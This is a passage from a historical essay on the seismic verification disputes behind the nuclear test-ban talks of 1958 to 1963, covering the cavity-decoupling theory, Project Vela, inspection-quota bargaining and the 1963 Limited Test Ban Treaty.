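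Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Later measurements fell between the American and Soviet estimates. The 1981 formula gives a 1 kt explosion in Nevada a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between them. By the tenfold rule and the modern count, about 9,000 earthquakes a year are at least that strong, so the original Geneva estimate of 10,000 was better than either revision. The same arithmetic gives fewer than 3,000 for an explosion at Balapan, which is close to the final Soviet figure. The Soviet figure was close largely by luck, since the Soviet Union had not yet fired a nuclear device underground.

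### The Berkner Panel and Project Vela

Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, had meanwhile asked Lloyd Berkner's panel how to improve the Geneva network without adding manned control posts. Richards and Zavales trace the panel to both the Hardtack II data and the cavity theory, but its first report, dated 7 January 1959, expressly left concealment aside. In that document, *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the members warned that their estimates had "all the limitations" of a very small sample. They thought four improvements were within reach:

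- analysing surface waves, which travel along the ground, as well as P-waves;
- placing unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, about 35 for each manned post;
- using 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, to make signals stand out up to two and a half times better from the noise;
- lowering seismometers into holes several thousand feet deep, which might improve the detection of weak signals tenfold.

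The panel's final report, in March, called for modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations around the world and about $18 million a year to improve seismology. Before 1960, the whole field had received about $0.7 million a year in U.S. national support. The panel also wanted the research run as "a single package, centrally directed and funded", according to the State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959). The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency took on the work as Project Vela, and the government provided money on the scale Berkner had asked for.

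Vela's most lasting product was the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most outside the United States. The first station began operating in 1961. Earlier seismologists had used a mixture of instruments and rarely shared the records outside their own institutions. The new stations all recorded in the same format, so analysts could compare different stations' records of a distant earthquake or explosion. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the Americans presented the network to host countries as basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose.

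Six of the network's stations recorded the first Soviet underground test, on 11 October 1961. An array of instruments at Fort Sill in Oklahoma appeared able to detect events of magnitude 4, which Americans then equated with 1 kt, from more than 2,000 miles (3,200 km) away. It could not identify events reliably until they approached the equivalent of 5 kt. Seismometers in deep boreholes were five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface, much as the panel had hoped.

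### What Gnome added

Gnome, the 3 kt explosion in New Mexican salt in December 1961, was good news for detection because stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. Its unexpectedly strong signals were also American scientists' first clear evidence that the relation between magnitude and yield could vary greatly by region.

Gnome was a setback for locating events. Seismologists had calculated positions as though waves crossed the crust at the same speed everywhere, and Gnome showed that they do not. The Soviet Union had proposed limiting inspectors to an area of 200 square kilometres around the calculated position, and Gnome's true site would have been outside it. The calculated depth was even further off, at about 130 km, when the device had exploded about 350 metres down. No one can drill to 130 km, so under the Soviet criteria the explosion would have counted as an earthquake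 and been exempt from inspection. Seismologists could correct for differences in the crust once they had measured them, but they had no such measurements for most of the Soviet Union.

### Surface waves

The method that eventually solved most of the identification problem compares P-waves with surface waves, which spread outwards like ripples on a pond and vibrate much more slowly, at about 20 seconds per cycle. An underground explosion makes far weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong P-waves. Analysts therefore calculate one magnitude from the P-waves (the body-wave magnitude, mb) and another from the surface waves (Ms). If Ms is unusually low for the mb, the event was probably an explosion.

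Brune, Espinosa and Oliver compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in California and Nevada. At the same short-period wave strength, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. Their paper came out on 1 June 1963, nine weeks before the three governments signed the limited ban. A few years later, Liebermann and Pomeroy measured a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9 for an American explosion in the Aleutian Islands, where an earthquake of the same body-wave magnitude would have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1. By 1971 other researchers had shown that comparing the two magnitudes worked in Nevada at body-wave magnitudes below 4.

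Sykes and colleagues later tested how well simple rules could identify seismic events of magnitude 4.5 and above. They could identify 90 per cent as earthquakes because they were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea, and comparing Ms with mb identified all the rest. Richards and Zavales conclude that these rules would apparently have been enough to monitor a ban on tests above magnitude 4.75, though the network would have needed more stations to cover Europe and Asia.

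The idea was not entirely new in 1963. In January 1959 the Berkner Panel had conservatively estimated that surface waves could identify at least a quarter, and possibly far more, of events equivalent to 5 kt or more as earthquakes. Researchers at Columbia University's Lamont observatory had already found differences between the surface waves of earthquakes and those of the Nevada explosions, using instruments built for other purposes. But with few exceptions, negotiators considered only P-waves until the treaty was signed.

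### An honest error and a worst-case assumption

Romney's testimony looks like an honest error. He was an expert, and Patrick Space Force Base's *Vindication comes to scientist 60 years later* reports that his methods located a secret Soviet thermonuclear explosion to within 10 km. Barth found no instruction telling the American scientists to stress the difficulties, and Hans Bethe, who wanted a ban, also thought the new data mattered. All three of Romney's main inputs erred on the pessimistic side, but three independent errors would do so by chance one time in eight. Later practice also confirmed the Americans' doubts about first motion.

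An honest estimate can be too high or too low, and better data will correct it. Someone who makes a worst-case assumption deliberately picks the least favourable value, usually because a mistake in the other direction seems more dangerous. Washington's response to the Hardtack II data moved from honest estimates towards worst-case assumptions. According to Smith's January 1959 summary of the agencies' views in *Note From Smith to Gray*, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to ban only atmospheric tests for the time being, and the Defense Department would ban only those underground tests that the Geneva network could identify, from about 20 kt upwards.

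The Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, argued that the United States must not accept an inadequate system in the hope that future improvements would make it adequate. That was a reasonable rule for a treaty that had to work from its first day, but McElroy applied it selectively. He objected that the panel's improvements rested on "inadequate data", while accepting the 20 kt figure, which rested on data that officials had described in the same words. The State Department instead proposed getting better data from more underground explosions, carried out jointly with the Soviet Union if possible.

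The problems raised by the earthquake estimates and the cavity theory compounded each other. A cavity that weakens a signal tenfold lowers its magnitude by one unit, and about ten times as many earthquakes occur at that level that could be confused with it. According to Barth, Latter's factor of 300 also implied that the network would miss an explosion of about 300 kt, twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Better records had lowered the earthquake counts by 1962, but the United States did not test the cavity theory with a nuclear explosion until 1966.

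## How the evasion claim entered the Geneva talks, 1959 to 1960

Diplomats from the three nuclear powers had been negotiating a test ban in Geneva since 31 October 1958, starting from the monitoring network that the experts had designed that summer. On 5 January 1959, as the talks resumed after Christmas, the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyen Tsarapkin, that the previous autumn's tests in Nevada suggested the network would identify underground explosions less well than the experts had thought. Wadsworth did not mention Albert Latter's theory about cavities. It reached the government's science advisers only that month, and the Soviet delegation did not hear it presented until December. By then most of the American scientists at Geneva considered it a much more serious problem than the Nevada data.

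### The January announcement

Officials had agreed on the announcement six days earlier. According to the State Department record of their meeting, John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, feared a leak because some journalists already knew about the results. Wadsworth predicted that the Soviet delegates would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data if someone approached them properly. Instead, Tsarapkin accused the Americans of looking for an excuse to send in ten times as many inspection teams. For ten months he refused to let scientists from the two sides discuss the figures.

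Jacobson and Stein give several reasons why the Americans had handed over the data without any proposal for dealing with them. Eisenhower felt the government must tell the truth to its negotiating partners and the public. Opponents of a ban could have leaked the results, with worse effects. Some State Department officials also doubted that the agencies in Washington could agree on any reasonable proposal. Wadsworth later wrote that the episode "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

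### Looking for ways to cheat

Edward Teller had concluded long before this that no control system could make a ban safe. In *Our Nuclear Future*, his 1958 book with Latter, and in a *Foreign Affairs* article that year, he asked whether it was wise to make agreements "which honesty will respect, but dishonesty can circumvent". He compared a test ban to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, and thought the bootlegger would almost certainly win.

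Jacobson and Stein remark that these views had little to do with science. The argument applies to any ban that monitoring cannot enforce perfectly, however small the gap. It also assumes that the United States would keep its word and that a cheating country could gain something important from tests small enough to hide. Teller and Latter defended the first assumption by arguing that too many Americans would refuse to help break a treaty. The second depended on the military value of small weapons, and Teller and Hans Bethe disagreed about that.

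After the 1958 conference, Teller asked scientists at RAND and at Livermore, the weapons laboratory he directed, to look for ways a clever violator could evade the proposed network. They suggested several, including a container that would expand like a lung, but none seemed very practical. Latter then returned to the cavity idea that Bethe had dismissed at Geneva, and concluded that Bethe's calculation did not apply to a cavity large enough for the surrounding rock to stay elastic. When the President's Science Advisory Committee visited Livermore in January 1959, Teller presented only the cavity idea. The committee's members, including Bethe, immediately accepted that it was sound in general terms.

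When the Berkner Panel discussed the theory, Bethe thought the decoupling factor might be 700, higher than Latter's estimate of 300. The panel published a factor of "ten or more", an understatement that Jacobson and Stein call "grossly misleading".

The government kept Latter's paper secret until October 1959, partly for fear of teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat, and released it to the public on 22 December. Secrecy distorted the American debate. Critics of a ban argued from the Nevada data although they were more worried about cavities, and supporters could not answer an objection that nobody was free to state. Some details still came out in June, when the Berkner Panel's findings appeared with a brief reference to decoupling and congressional committees discussed plans for the Cowboy experiments.

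James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, treated the theory as a reason for research. In February he and James Fisk, who had led the Western experts in 1958, widened the Berkner Panel's task to include concealment, and in April he helped arrange the programme that became Project Vela. But the government moved faster to test whether a cavity could muffle an explosion than to test whether better instruments could improve the network. One reason, according to Jacobson and Stein, was that several policy-makers thought the theory, if valid, would probably rule out a ban on underground tests. They held this view before anyone knew how large the effect was or whether a tester could use it.

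### Eisenhower's offer of April 1959

On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev offering two options. The two sides could continue towards a complete ban if the Soviet Union changed its position on the veto and on inspections, and agreed to early talks on detecting high-altitude tests. Otherwise they could first ban tests in the atmosphere up to 50 km and keep working on the rest. Richards and Zavales describe the letter as a proposal to ban only "policeable" tests, which fits the second option but leaves out the first.

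Jacobson and Stein trace the second option to McCone's suggestion in late January, but the Atomic Energy Commission had proposed it a month earlier, in a letter attached to the State Department record of the December meeting. The Commission wanted a treaty to prohibit only tests "which are detectable and identifiable", so what the treaty could ban would depend on how well the instruments performed. In the same set of papers, the science advisers warned that an atmospheric ban would deal with fallout but would probably do little to slow weapons development.

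Khrushchev rejected the atmospheric ban for the same reason, that it would allow the arms race to continue underground and in space. He also insisted that all tests could be policed.

Wadsworth asked for control posts on Soviet soil even for the limited ban, although Senator Albert Gore had argued months earlier that the United States could monitor atmospheric tests with its existing national systems. The State Department wanted the posts because it hoped to gain experience of running a control system, and the CIA wanted them because it hoped to penetrate Soviet secrecy. Both agencies therefore asked for more monitoring than they needed to detect a violation.

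### Technical Working Group II

On 2 November 1959 Wadsworth announced that the United States would present its seismic data alone if the Soviet Union still refused to discuss them. The next day Tsarapkin proposed a meeting of scientists. The group, known as Technical Working Group II because an earlier one had dealt with tests in space, met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December. Fisk led the American delegation, Yevgeni Fedorov the Soviet one and William Penney the British one. The two sides fought over the Hardtack II recordings at this meeting.

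A week after it began, Bethe and Latter presented the cavity theory. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist in the American delegation, later explained why the Americans raised it at all. Panofsky (2005), in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe*, writes that the Science Advisory Committee expected the information to become public anyway and feared for American scientific credibility if the delegation had held it back. The delegation chose Bethe because he was a careful physicist who was known to want a ban. It hoped he could persuade the Soviet scientists that the problem was serious without making them think that the United States wanted to wreck the talks. (Panofsky's memoir swaps the numbers of the two working groups.)

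Bethe called the task a "doubtful honor" in his 1960 *Atlantic* essay, "The Case for Ending Nuclear Tests". In a passage that Jacobson and Stein quote, he wrote that he had felt "deeply embarrassed" because the theory implied that the Americans thought the Russians capable of cheating on a massive scale. He also had to tell the meeting that his calculation of the year before was "not correct".

Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned". Fedorov questioned whether the agenda allowed the subject, then said Latter's contribution was much like his previous one, the book with Teller. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet side asked why a country serious about an agreement should spend time and money devising ways to evade it. They place this reaction in early 1959, but it fits better after the December presentation. Panofsky remembers the Soviet delegates asking after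 that presentation whether the Americans had political motives.

The suspicion was reasonable, since Teller had started the search to show that the network was inadequate. But his motives had no bearing on whether the theory was right, and anyone who designs a monitoring system has to look for ways to defeat it. Panofsky raises a better objection, which is that the evasion schemes rested on an unstated assumption that the Soviet Union would do whatever it could. Latter's physics could show that a hidden test was possible, but not whether a government would think one worth the cost and the risk.

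The Soviet scientists first tried to refute the theory. After several formal sessions and private meetings, they accepted that it was valid but maintained that nobody had proved it would work in practice. There was little evidence either way. The British had learned of the theory in the summer and had set off a few small TNT charges in cavities, with results that tended to support it. The first Cowboy charge went off only the day before the meeting ended, and the group never discussed the project. It also didn't discuss whether anyone could build a large enough cavity, although the Americans had brought to Geneva an oil-industry specialist who had been studying the question.

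The scientists also agreed on much about how to improve the network. Latter himself thought of one of the more significant improvements during the meeting and presented it at the second-to-last session. But whenever Fedorov asked for a formal recommendation, the Americans replied that they did not yet know enough to make one. They treated an untested method of hiding explosions as a serious weakness in the network but gave no credit to untested methods of detecting them. This made the network look worse than a balanced estimate would have. The Americans were cautious because they feared that nobody could add anything to an agreement once the governments had signed it.

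The group also failed to agree on which seismic events should be open to inspection. The Americans complained that the Soviet criteria would have classified Logan and Blanca, both nuclear explosions, as earthquakes. Fedorov complained that the American criteria would leave most events under suspicion. He said their purpose as scientists was to help their political officers identify suspicious events, and Fisk answered that "science is not the servant of political expediency".

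The group produced a short procedural report with four annexes. One listed the improvements everyone agreed on, and the other three gave the separate conclusions of the American, British and Soviet delegations. The British sided with the Americans except on the magnitude of the explosions and the number of comparable earthquakes. Panofsky remembers the group agreeing on how an explosion's signal relates to its yield, but the annexes show that it did not. Eleven days after the meeting, Eisenhower publicly blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" for the failure. He declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first.

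### The threshold treaty

In January 1960 Khrushchev conceded in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that a country might be able to camouflage some underground explosions. He thought the shame of exposure would deter violations. The Americans wanted a firmer safeguard, and on 11 February they proposed a treaty that would at first ban only the tests they believed they could monitor. It would cover explosions in the atmosphere, under water, in space as far out as the parties could agree on controls, and underground above seismic magnitude 4.75. American experts equated that magnitude with a tamped explosion of about 20 kt in Nevada. The three countries would do research together so that they could lower the threshold later.

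Killian's committee had listed a threshold among its options in December 1958, and Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had thought it might be the best solution. A threshold removed the need to detect every small test, because small tests would be legal. It also made cavities less important, though the negotiators do not seem to have discussed this. The limit applied to the seismic signal rather than the yield, so a muffled explosion that stayed below magnitude 4.75 would apparently have broken no rule. Richards and Zavales point out that the treaty would also have had an effect nobody foresaw. It would have restricted Soviet tests more tightly than American ones, because the same magnitude corresponded to a much smaller yield at the site in Kazakhstan that the Soviet Union later developed.

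Tsarapkin at first called the proposal an invitation to renew the arms race. On 19 March he accepted the threshold and the joint research, on the condition that all three countries also refrain from tests below magnitude 4.75 while the research went on, perhaps for four or five years. The treaty would then stop all testing immediately, and monitoring good enough to verify the full ban would come later.

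Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said the offer had "the appearance of a phony" because it relied on trust where there were no controls. Inside the government, McCone opposed it, but the other senior officials recommended accepting it with conditions. James Douglas, by then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, argued that stationing international inspectors inside the Soviet Union would be worth more than anything the United States could gain from further tests. George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian as science adviser, supported him. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, added that the United States was still ahead in nuclear weapons and would benefit from a freeze. Neither Douglas's argument nor Dulles's required the network to detect every muffled explosion.

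Eisenhower agreed with the majority and was willing to accept, for a limited period, the risk that McCone considered intolerable. On 29 March he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a voluntary moratorium on the smaller tests, to begin once the three powers had signed the treaty and arranged the research.

The negotiators still had to settle what would happen when the moratorium ended. The Western governments wanted to be free to test again if the research had failed, while the Soviet Union wanted the pledge to continue until the parties agreed otherwise. Jacobson and Stein think the Soviet position may have reflected the cavity theory. If no acceptable network could ever reliably detect tests muffled in cavities, the research would always fall short of complete control, and the United States would always have a reason to resume testing.

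### The hearings of April 1960

While the diplomats worked on these details, two subcommittees of the Joint Committee held four days of public hearings, beginning on 19 April. Most of the scientists who had taken part in the negotiations testified. TIME wrote that the witnesses agreed unanimously that the "black art" of hiding small explosions was "fast outstripping the infant science of detection".

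The witnesses broadly agreed in their estimates that the network designed in 1958 could deal with tamped explosions down to about 19 kt. They disagreed about explosions in cavities. Teller considered decoupling a major weakness that nobody was likely to remedy. Bethe doubted that decoupling was practical, especially for explosions of tens of kilotons, and thought monitors could overcome it. He calculated that with foreseeable improvements in instruments, about 600 control posts in the Soviet Union could detect even a muffled explosion of 20 kt. This was scientifically hopeful but politically useless, because it required almost thirty times as many posts as the Americans were about to request.

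Panofsky told the committee that the Hardtack II data had probably received too much attention in the United States, because the uncertainty about small earthquakes was larger than the correction those data had introduced. The hearings also showed how hard it would be for inspectors to find proof of an underground test. Some members of Congress concluded that an inspection had almost no chance of success, which made the Senate less likely to approve a complete ban, whatever the negotiators achieved.

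### How much detection is enough?

Throughout these months, officials asked scientists how much a network could detect, then treated the answer as settling how much detection a treaty needed. The first question is technical, but the second depends on what a hidden test would be worth to the country that carried it out, how much risk of exposure would deter that country, and what other countries would lose without a treaty. Richards and Zavales find the same confusion in the 1958 Bethe panel and say it persisted in later test-ban debates.

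At the December 1958 meeting, Christian Herter, then Acting Secretary of State, asked how airtight the control system had to be. A Defense Department official replied that random inspections would give fairly good protection, and the State Department record shows no further attempt to set a standard. Yet the science advisers' paper for that meeting had set out the choice. A threshold of 20 kt would carry little risk of violation but allow a great deal of weapons development, while a threshold of 1 kt would allow very little development but carry substantially more risk. The advisers wrote that the right level depended on the aims of the agreement and on how much risk the government would accept.

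The government did not make that choice. When Khrushchev suggested a fixed number of inspections in the spring of 1959, McCone argued that the matter was technical, so the experts' judgement should prevail. The State Department replied that it was political. Just before Technical Working Group II, Herter, now Secretary of State, moved closer to McCone's position. He told reporters that the United States would find it difficult to accept a complete ban if its scientists judged the instruments "not good enough to be an effective deterrent". But whether the instruments would deter cheating depended on what a Soviet leader would fear, and seismologists had no special knowledge of that.

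Jacobson and Stein note that handing the question to scientists let both supporters and opponents of a ban avoid saying what risk they would accept. Supporters could back the technical talks hoping for a solution, while opponents could back them expecting a breakdown. Many of the American scientists left the meeting convinced that the number of inspections was essentially a political matter, as the Soviet Union had maintained.

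Teller and Bethe both accepted a figure of about 19 kt at the hearings but still disagreed about a treaty, partly because they disagreed about the value of small tactical weapons. Teller expected these weapons to be important, so he thought a country could gain a great deal from tests below that level. Bethe thought such weapons had only marginal value.

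## From evasion claims to inspection quotas and the limited ban of 1963

By the spring of 1960 the three governments had the outline of a treaty, but they had not agreed how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events in the Soviet Union. The claims about evasion directly affected how many visits American officials wanted. If explosions gave weaker signals than the Geneva experts had assumed, and more earthquakes resembled them, more events would go unexplained each year. The officials wanted inspectors to visit a certain share of the unexplained events, so every rise in the estimated number of these events meant more visits.

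Burr and Montford describe a briefing on 23 July 1959 in which George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, took this reasoning to its limit. Using the inflated earthquake counts of that year, he estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 seismic events a year equivalent to a half-kiloton explosion. Unless inspectors visited all of them, he argued, they had a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below 5 kt. A cavity with a decoupling factor of 200 would make a 100 kt explosion look like one of these small events. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Both of Kistiakowsky's inputs were too pessimistic. American scientists lowered the earthquake count within three years, and no nuclear test is known to have achieved a decoupling factor of 200, even at yields far below 100 kt.

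Senior officials had discussed a quota of 100 inspections a year that June. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought even 100 was not quite enough, since it would cover every event above 5 kt but only about 5 per cent of the smaller ones. Khrushchev had written to Eisenhower a month earlier that "no large number would be necessary", because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect".

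### From twenty inspections to seven

The American threshold proposal of February 1960 accepted the idea of a yearly quota, which officials put at about 20 inspections in the Soviet Union. Richards and Zavales say this was probably 30 per cent of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, a share its drafters considered large enough to deter cheating. Burr and Montford, working from the record of a meeting that May, give 20 per cent. The first percentage implies about 67 unidentified events a year, and the second about 100.

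The Soviet delegation first proposed a number of inspections on 26 July 1960, when it offered three a year without a veto. Jacobson and Stein add that the two sides also disagreed about when inspections could begin. The Soviet Union wanted none during the first phase of building control posts, which it expected to take four years, while the Western powers wanted them to start after two years.

| Date | American and British position, inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
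|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, no number given | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number put forward at Moscow | None |

President Kennedy took office in January 1961 and at first kept the figure at 20 inspections, offering the Soviet Union the same number in each of the two Western countries. In May his negotiators said they could accept as few as 12. But the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and in November it withdrew its offer of three. It said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Soviet diplomats now argued that each country could monitor a ban from outside the other's territory.

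The charge of espionage was useful in propaganda, but Khrushchev also seems to have believed it. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Late in 1962 the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had given the West important information about Soviet strategic forces. Senior American officials privately hoped that inspection would make Soviet society less closed. Burr and Montford judge that Khrushchev's suspicions were "not completely off the mark". An inspector who found no sign of a test might still see other things the Soviet Union wanted to hide, so Moscow had a reason to resist inspections even if it never intended to cheat.

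In the autumn of 1962 the two positions seemed to converge, partly through a misunderstanding. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections, because he believed Dean had offered two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide supported him. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records Dean as saying he had told Kuznetsov that only two of the eight to ten inspections had to be in regions with few earthquakes, which may explain the confusion.

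The last inspection quota the Americans proposed was seven. Time dates it to February 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported it that March, and Jacobson and Stein use it in describing the Senate's objections. In private, the government would have accepted fewer inspections. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy had authorised William Foster, head of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to settle at five. On 6 February, Foster told McCone, who by then ran the CIA, that he would accept six, according to McCone's own note of the conversation, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*.

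### Black boxes

The negotiators also bargained over automatic seismic stations. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on arms control, suggested placing sealed stations in both countries. Diplomats called them black boxes. They would record ground movements without a resident foreign staff, and the recordings might show that a doubtful event was an earthquake. On-site inspections were for events that remained doubtful after analysts had studied all the recordings.

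The Soviet Union proposed that black boxes replace both internationally supervised control posts and inspections. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, replied that the boxes could not replace inspections, because scientists knew too little about the character of Soviet earthquakes.

The figures for boxes and inspections are easy to confuse. Moscow offered three black boxes and, separately, two or three inspections. Washington asked for ten boxes, and Richards and Zavales report that it might have accepted seven, which was also its final figure for inspections.

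Foster and the Soviet envoys held ten private meetings in New York and Washington between 14 and 31 January 1963, and British diplomats soon joined them. They made some practical progress on the boxes. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on these talks says the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations on its territory, and the Americans supplied proposed sites and background noise measurements. James Goodby, an American official who worked on the talks, took a *National Geographic* map to the Soviet mission and marked the American choices with crosses, he recalled in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of interviews with diplomats.

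In the talks on inspections, the Western side wanted to settle how inspectors would work before discussing how often they would come. Goodby explains in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that it hoped to accept fewer inspections in exchange for more thorough ones, since one thorough inspection might be worth several restricted ones. The Soviet envoys would discuss only the number, and on 31 January they ended the talks without agreement. Goodby thinks Khrushchev was deeply offended because he believed the Americans had refused a concession he had made in good faith.

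Kennedy was convinced that the Senate would never approve two or three inspections after the government had recently asked for twenty, and Goodby thinks he was right. The request for twenty was based on earthquake estimates that American scientists had abandoned by the summer of 1962, but it still made any smaller number look like a retreat.

### What three inspections could catch

The value of three inspections depended heavily on the number of unidentified seismic events. The coverage figures for three inspections are the author's own rough arithmetic, not official estimates. In 1960 the United States meant 20 inspections to cover 30 per cent of unidentified events, which implies about 67 events a year. Three inspections would have covered about 4.5 per cent of them. By 1962, research under Project Vela had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 15 unidentified events a year of magnitude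 4.75 or more, so three inspections would have covered 20 to 30 per cent. At the lower estimate, the Soviet offer of three gave the same coverage that the Americans had wanted from 20 inspections two years before.

A government that wanted to develop a new weapon would probably need more than one test, and each test would add to the risk of discovery. If *p* is the chance that inspectors visit the site of any one test, and *n* is the number of tests, the chance that they visit at least one site is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 30 per cent and three tests, inspectors would have about a 34 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of missing all three, and so about a 66 per cent chance of visiting at least one.

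| Inspections a year | Unidentified events a year | Chance of visiting a single test | Chance of visiting at least one of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 30% | 66% |
| 3 | 67 | 4.5% | 13% |
| 3 | 15 | 20% | 49% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 66% |
| 7 | 15 | 47% | 85% |
| 7 | 10 | 70% | 97% |

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose events at random, so each test has the same chance of a visit. Intelligence reports could have pointed them to the more suspicious events, which would raise the odds. The calculation also assumes that inspectors always find the test once they arrive, which was far from certain. If they succeeded only half the time, the 66 per cent would fall to 39 per cent.

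The third assumption, that only events of magnitude 4.75 or more count, no longer matched the treaty under discussion. The American draft of August 1962 dropped the threshold and banned all tests, so smaller events mattered too. Foster told McCone in February 1963 to expect 40 or 50 unidentified events a year, and thought that intelligence might eliminate as many as half. If 20 to 25 remained, three inspections would cover 12 to 15 per cent of them, and seven would cover 28 to 35 per cent. On Foster's figures, the United States therefore needed about seven inspections to match the coverage it had sought in 1960. American officials may not have arrived at seven this way, but the number was less arbitrary than it looked beside the Soviet offer of three.

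Inspectors chose among events that stations had detected, and a test in a cavity might produce a signal too weak to register. A larger inspection quota helped with explosions that looked like earthquakes, but monitors needed more sensitive instruments or some other source of information to catch a well-muffled one.

Foster believed the Soviet Union could probably hide a single test below the detection threshold, or perhaps a few, but would risk discovery if it carried out a meaningful series. McCone had doubts. Foster was relying largely on intercepted communications, and McCone pointed out that the Soviet Union could prevent interception by using land lines. He also noted that the agreement gave inspectors no access to laboratories or testing areas, where a government might secretly prepare for a future series.

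### Opposition in Washington

On 31 January 1963, the day the private talks ended, Edward Teller told a group of influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Representative Craig Hosmer led a Republican committee on nuclear testing that became one of the treaty's most persistent critics.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on verification in March. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist, testified that the proposed system could detect most explosions of at least 1 kt in granite. The limit was 2 to 6 kt in tuff and 20 kt in alluvium. These figures were much better than the ones he had given in 1959. But he also told the committee that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 200. A critic who applied that factor to any yield could make the improvement look worthless, because a 100 kt explosion would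 again resemble one of 0.5 kt, below every limit Romney had listed.

A treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate's votes, and Kennedy wanted a larger majority. Jacobson and Stein write that many senators had grave reservations about seven inspections, so a treaty with three would have had almost no chance. Even if the two governments had compromised on five, Kennedy would have had to persuade senators who thought seven too few.

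The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also opposed the comprehensive draft. Their first objection, in a review that spring, was that the treaty would prohibit tests "which have essentially no probability of detection". They argued that the United States would obey while the Soviet Union could go on testing in secret. They also concluded that seven inspections "would not provide a reasonable deterrent", given the number of suspicious events. They complained that the draft made it too hard to start an inspection, confined inspectors to too small an area and left the host country in charge of their transport and supplies.

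The Chiefs wanted to permit tests below a realistic detection threshold, much as Eisenhower had proposed in 1960. Kennedy's government had dropped its threshold in 1962, partly because seismic magnitudes were hard to determine, and regarded this as a major concession to Moscow. Dropping the threshold also exposed the treaty to the complaint that it banned explosions nobody could detect. Goodby recalls that the Chiefs had been lukewarm about the 1962 draft but had not objected to it. Jacobson and Stein found no satisfactory explanation for the Chiefs' earlier position.

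Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, disagreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At a meeting in April he said the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one, because he feared that nuclear weapons would spread to other countries. He was comparing the two risks, while the Chiefs were asking whether a treaty would leave room for Soviet cheating. On 14 June, senior officials decided to keep seeking a comprehensive ban, although the Chiefs dissented.

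### The Moscow talks

The Soviet position had hardened too. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March that he "would add not a single one" to the two or three inspections he had offered, and in June he said publicly that he would permit none. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and for the first time he did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had proposed such a treaty the previous August, alongside their comprehensive draft, but the Soviet Union had rejected it.

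The American diplomat Averell Harriman and the British science minister, Lord Hailsham, opened talks with Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. They had agreed beforehand to stress the principle of inspection and to avoid numbers at first. When they suggested safeguards against spying, Khrushchev compared them to a cat that promises to leave the bacon alone. He then withdrew his December offer of two or three inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting quotes Harriman's report that there was "obviously no use arguing point". Harriman and Hailsham put on record that their governments preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept the narrower one, without inspections, as a first step.

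The American delegation included a seismologist, Frank Press, but Soviet officials said all their seismologists were out of town or busy. After a few days the Western side stopped pressing for a comprehensive ban. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. The negotiators also no longer had to decide whether anyone could hide a test in a cavity, because governments could legally test underground.

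The three delegations initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July 1963, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that carries it out. The debris rule prevents a state from covering a surface test with a little earth and calling it underground. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The treaty has no verification provisions, because the governments expected to monitor it with their own instruments.

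### The price of ratification

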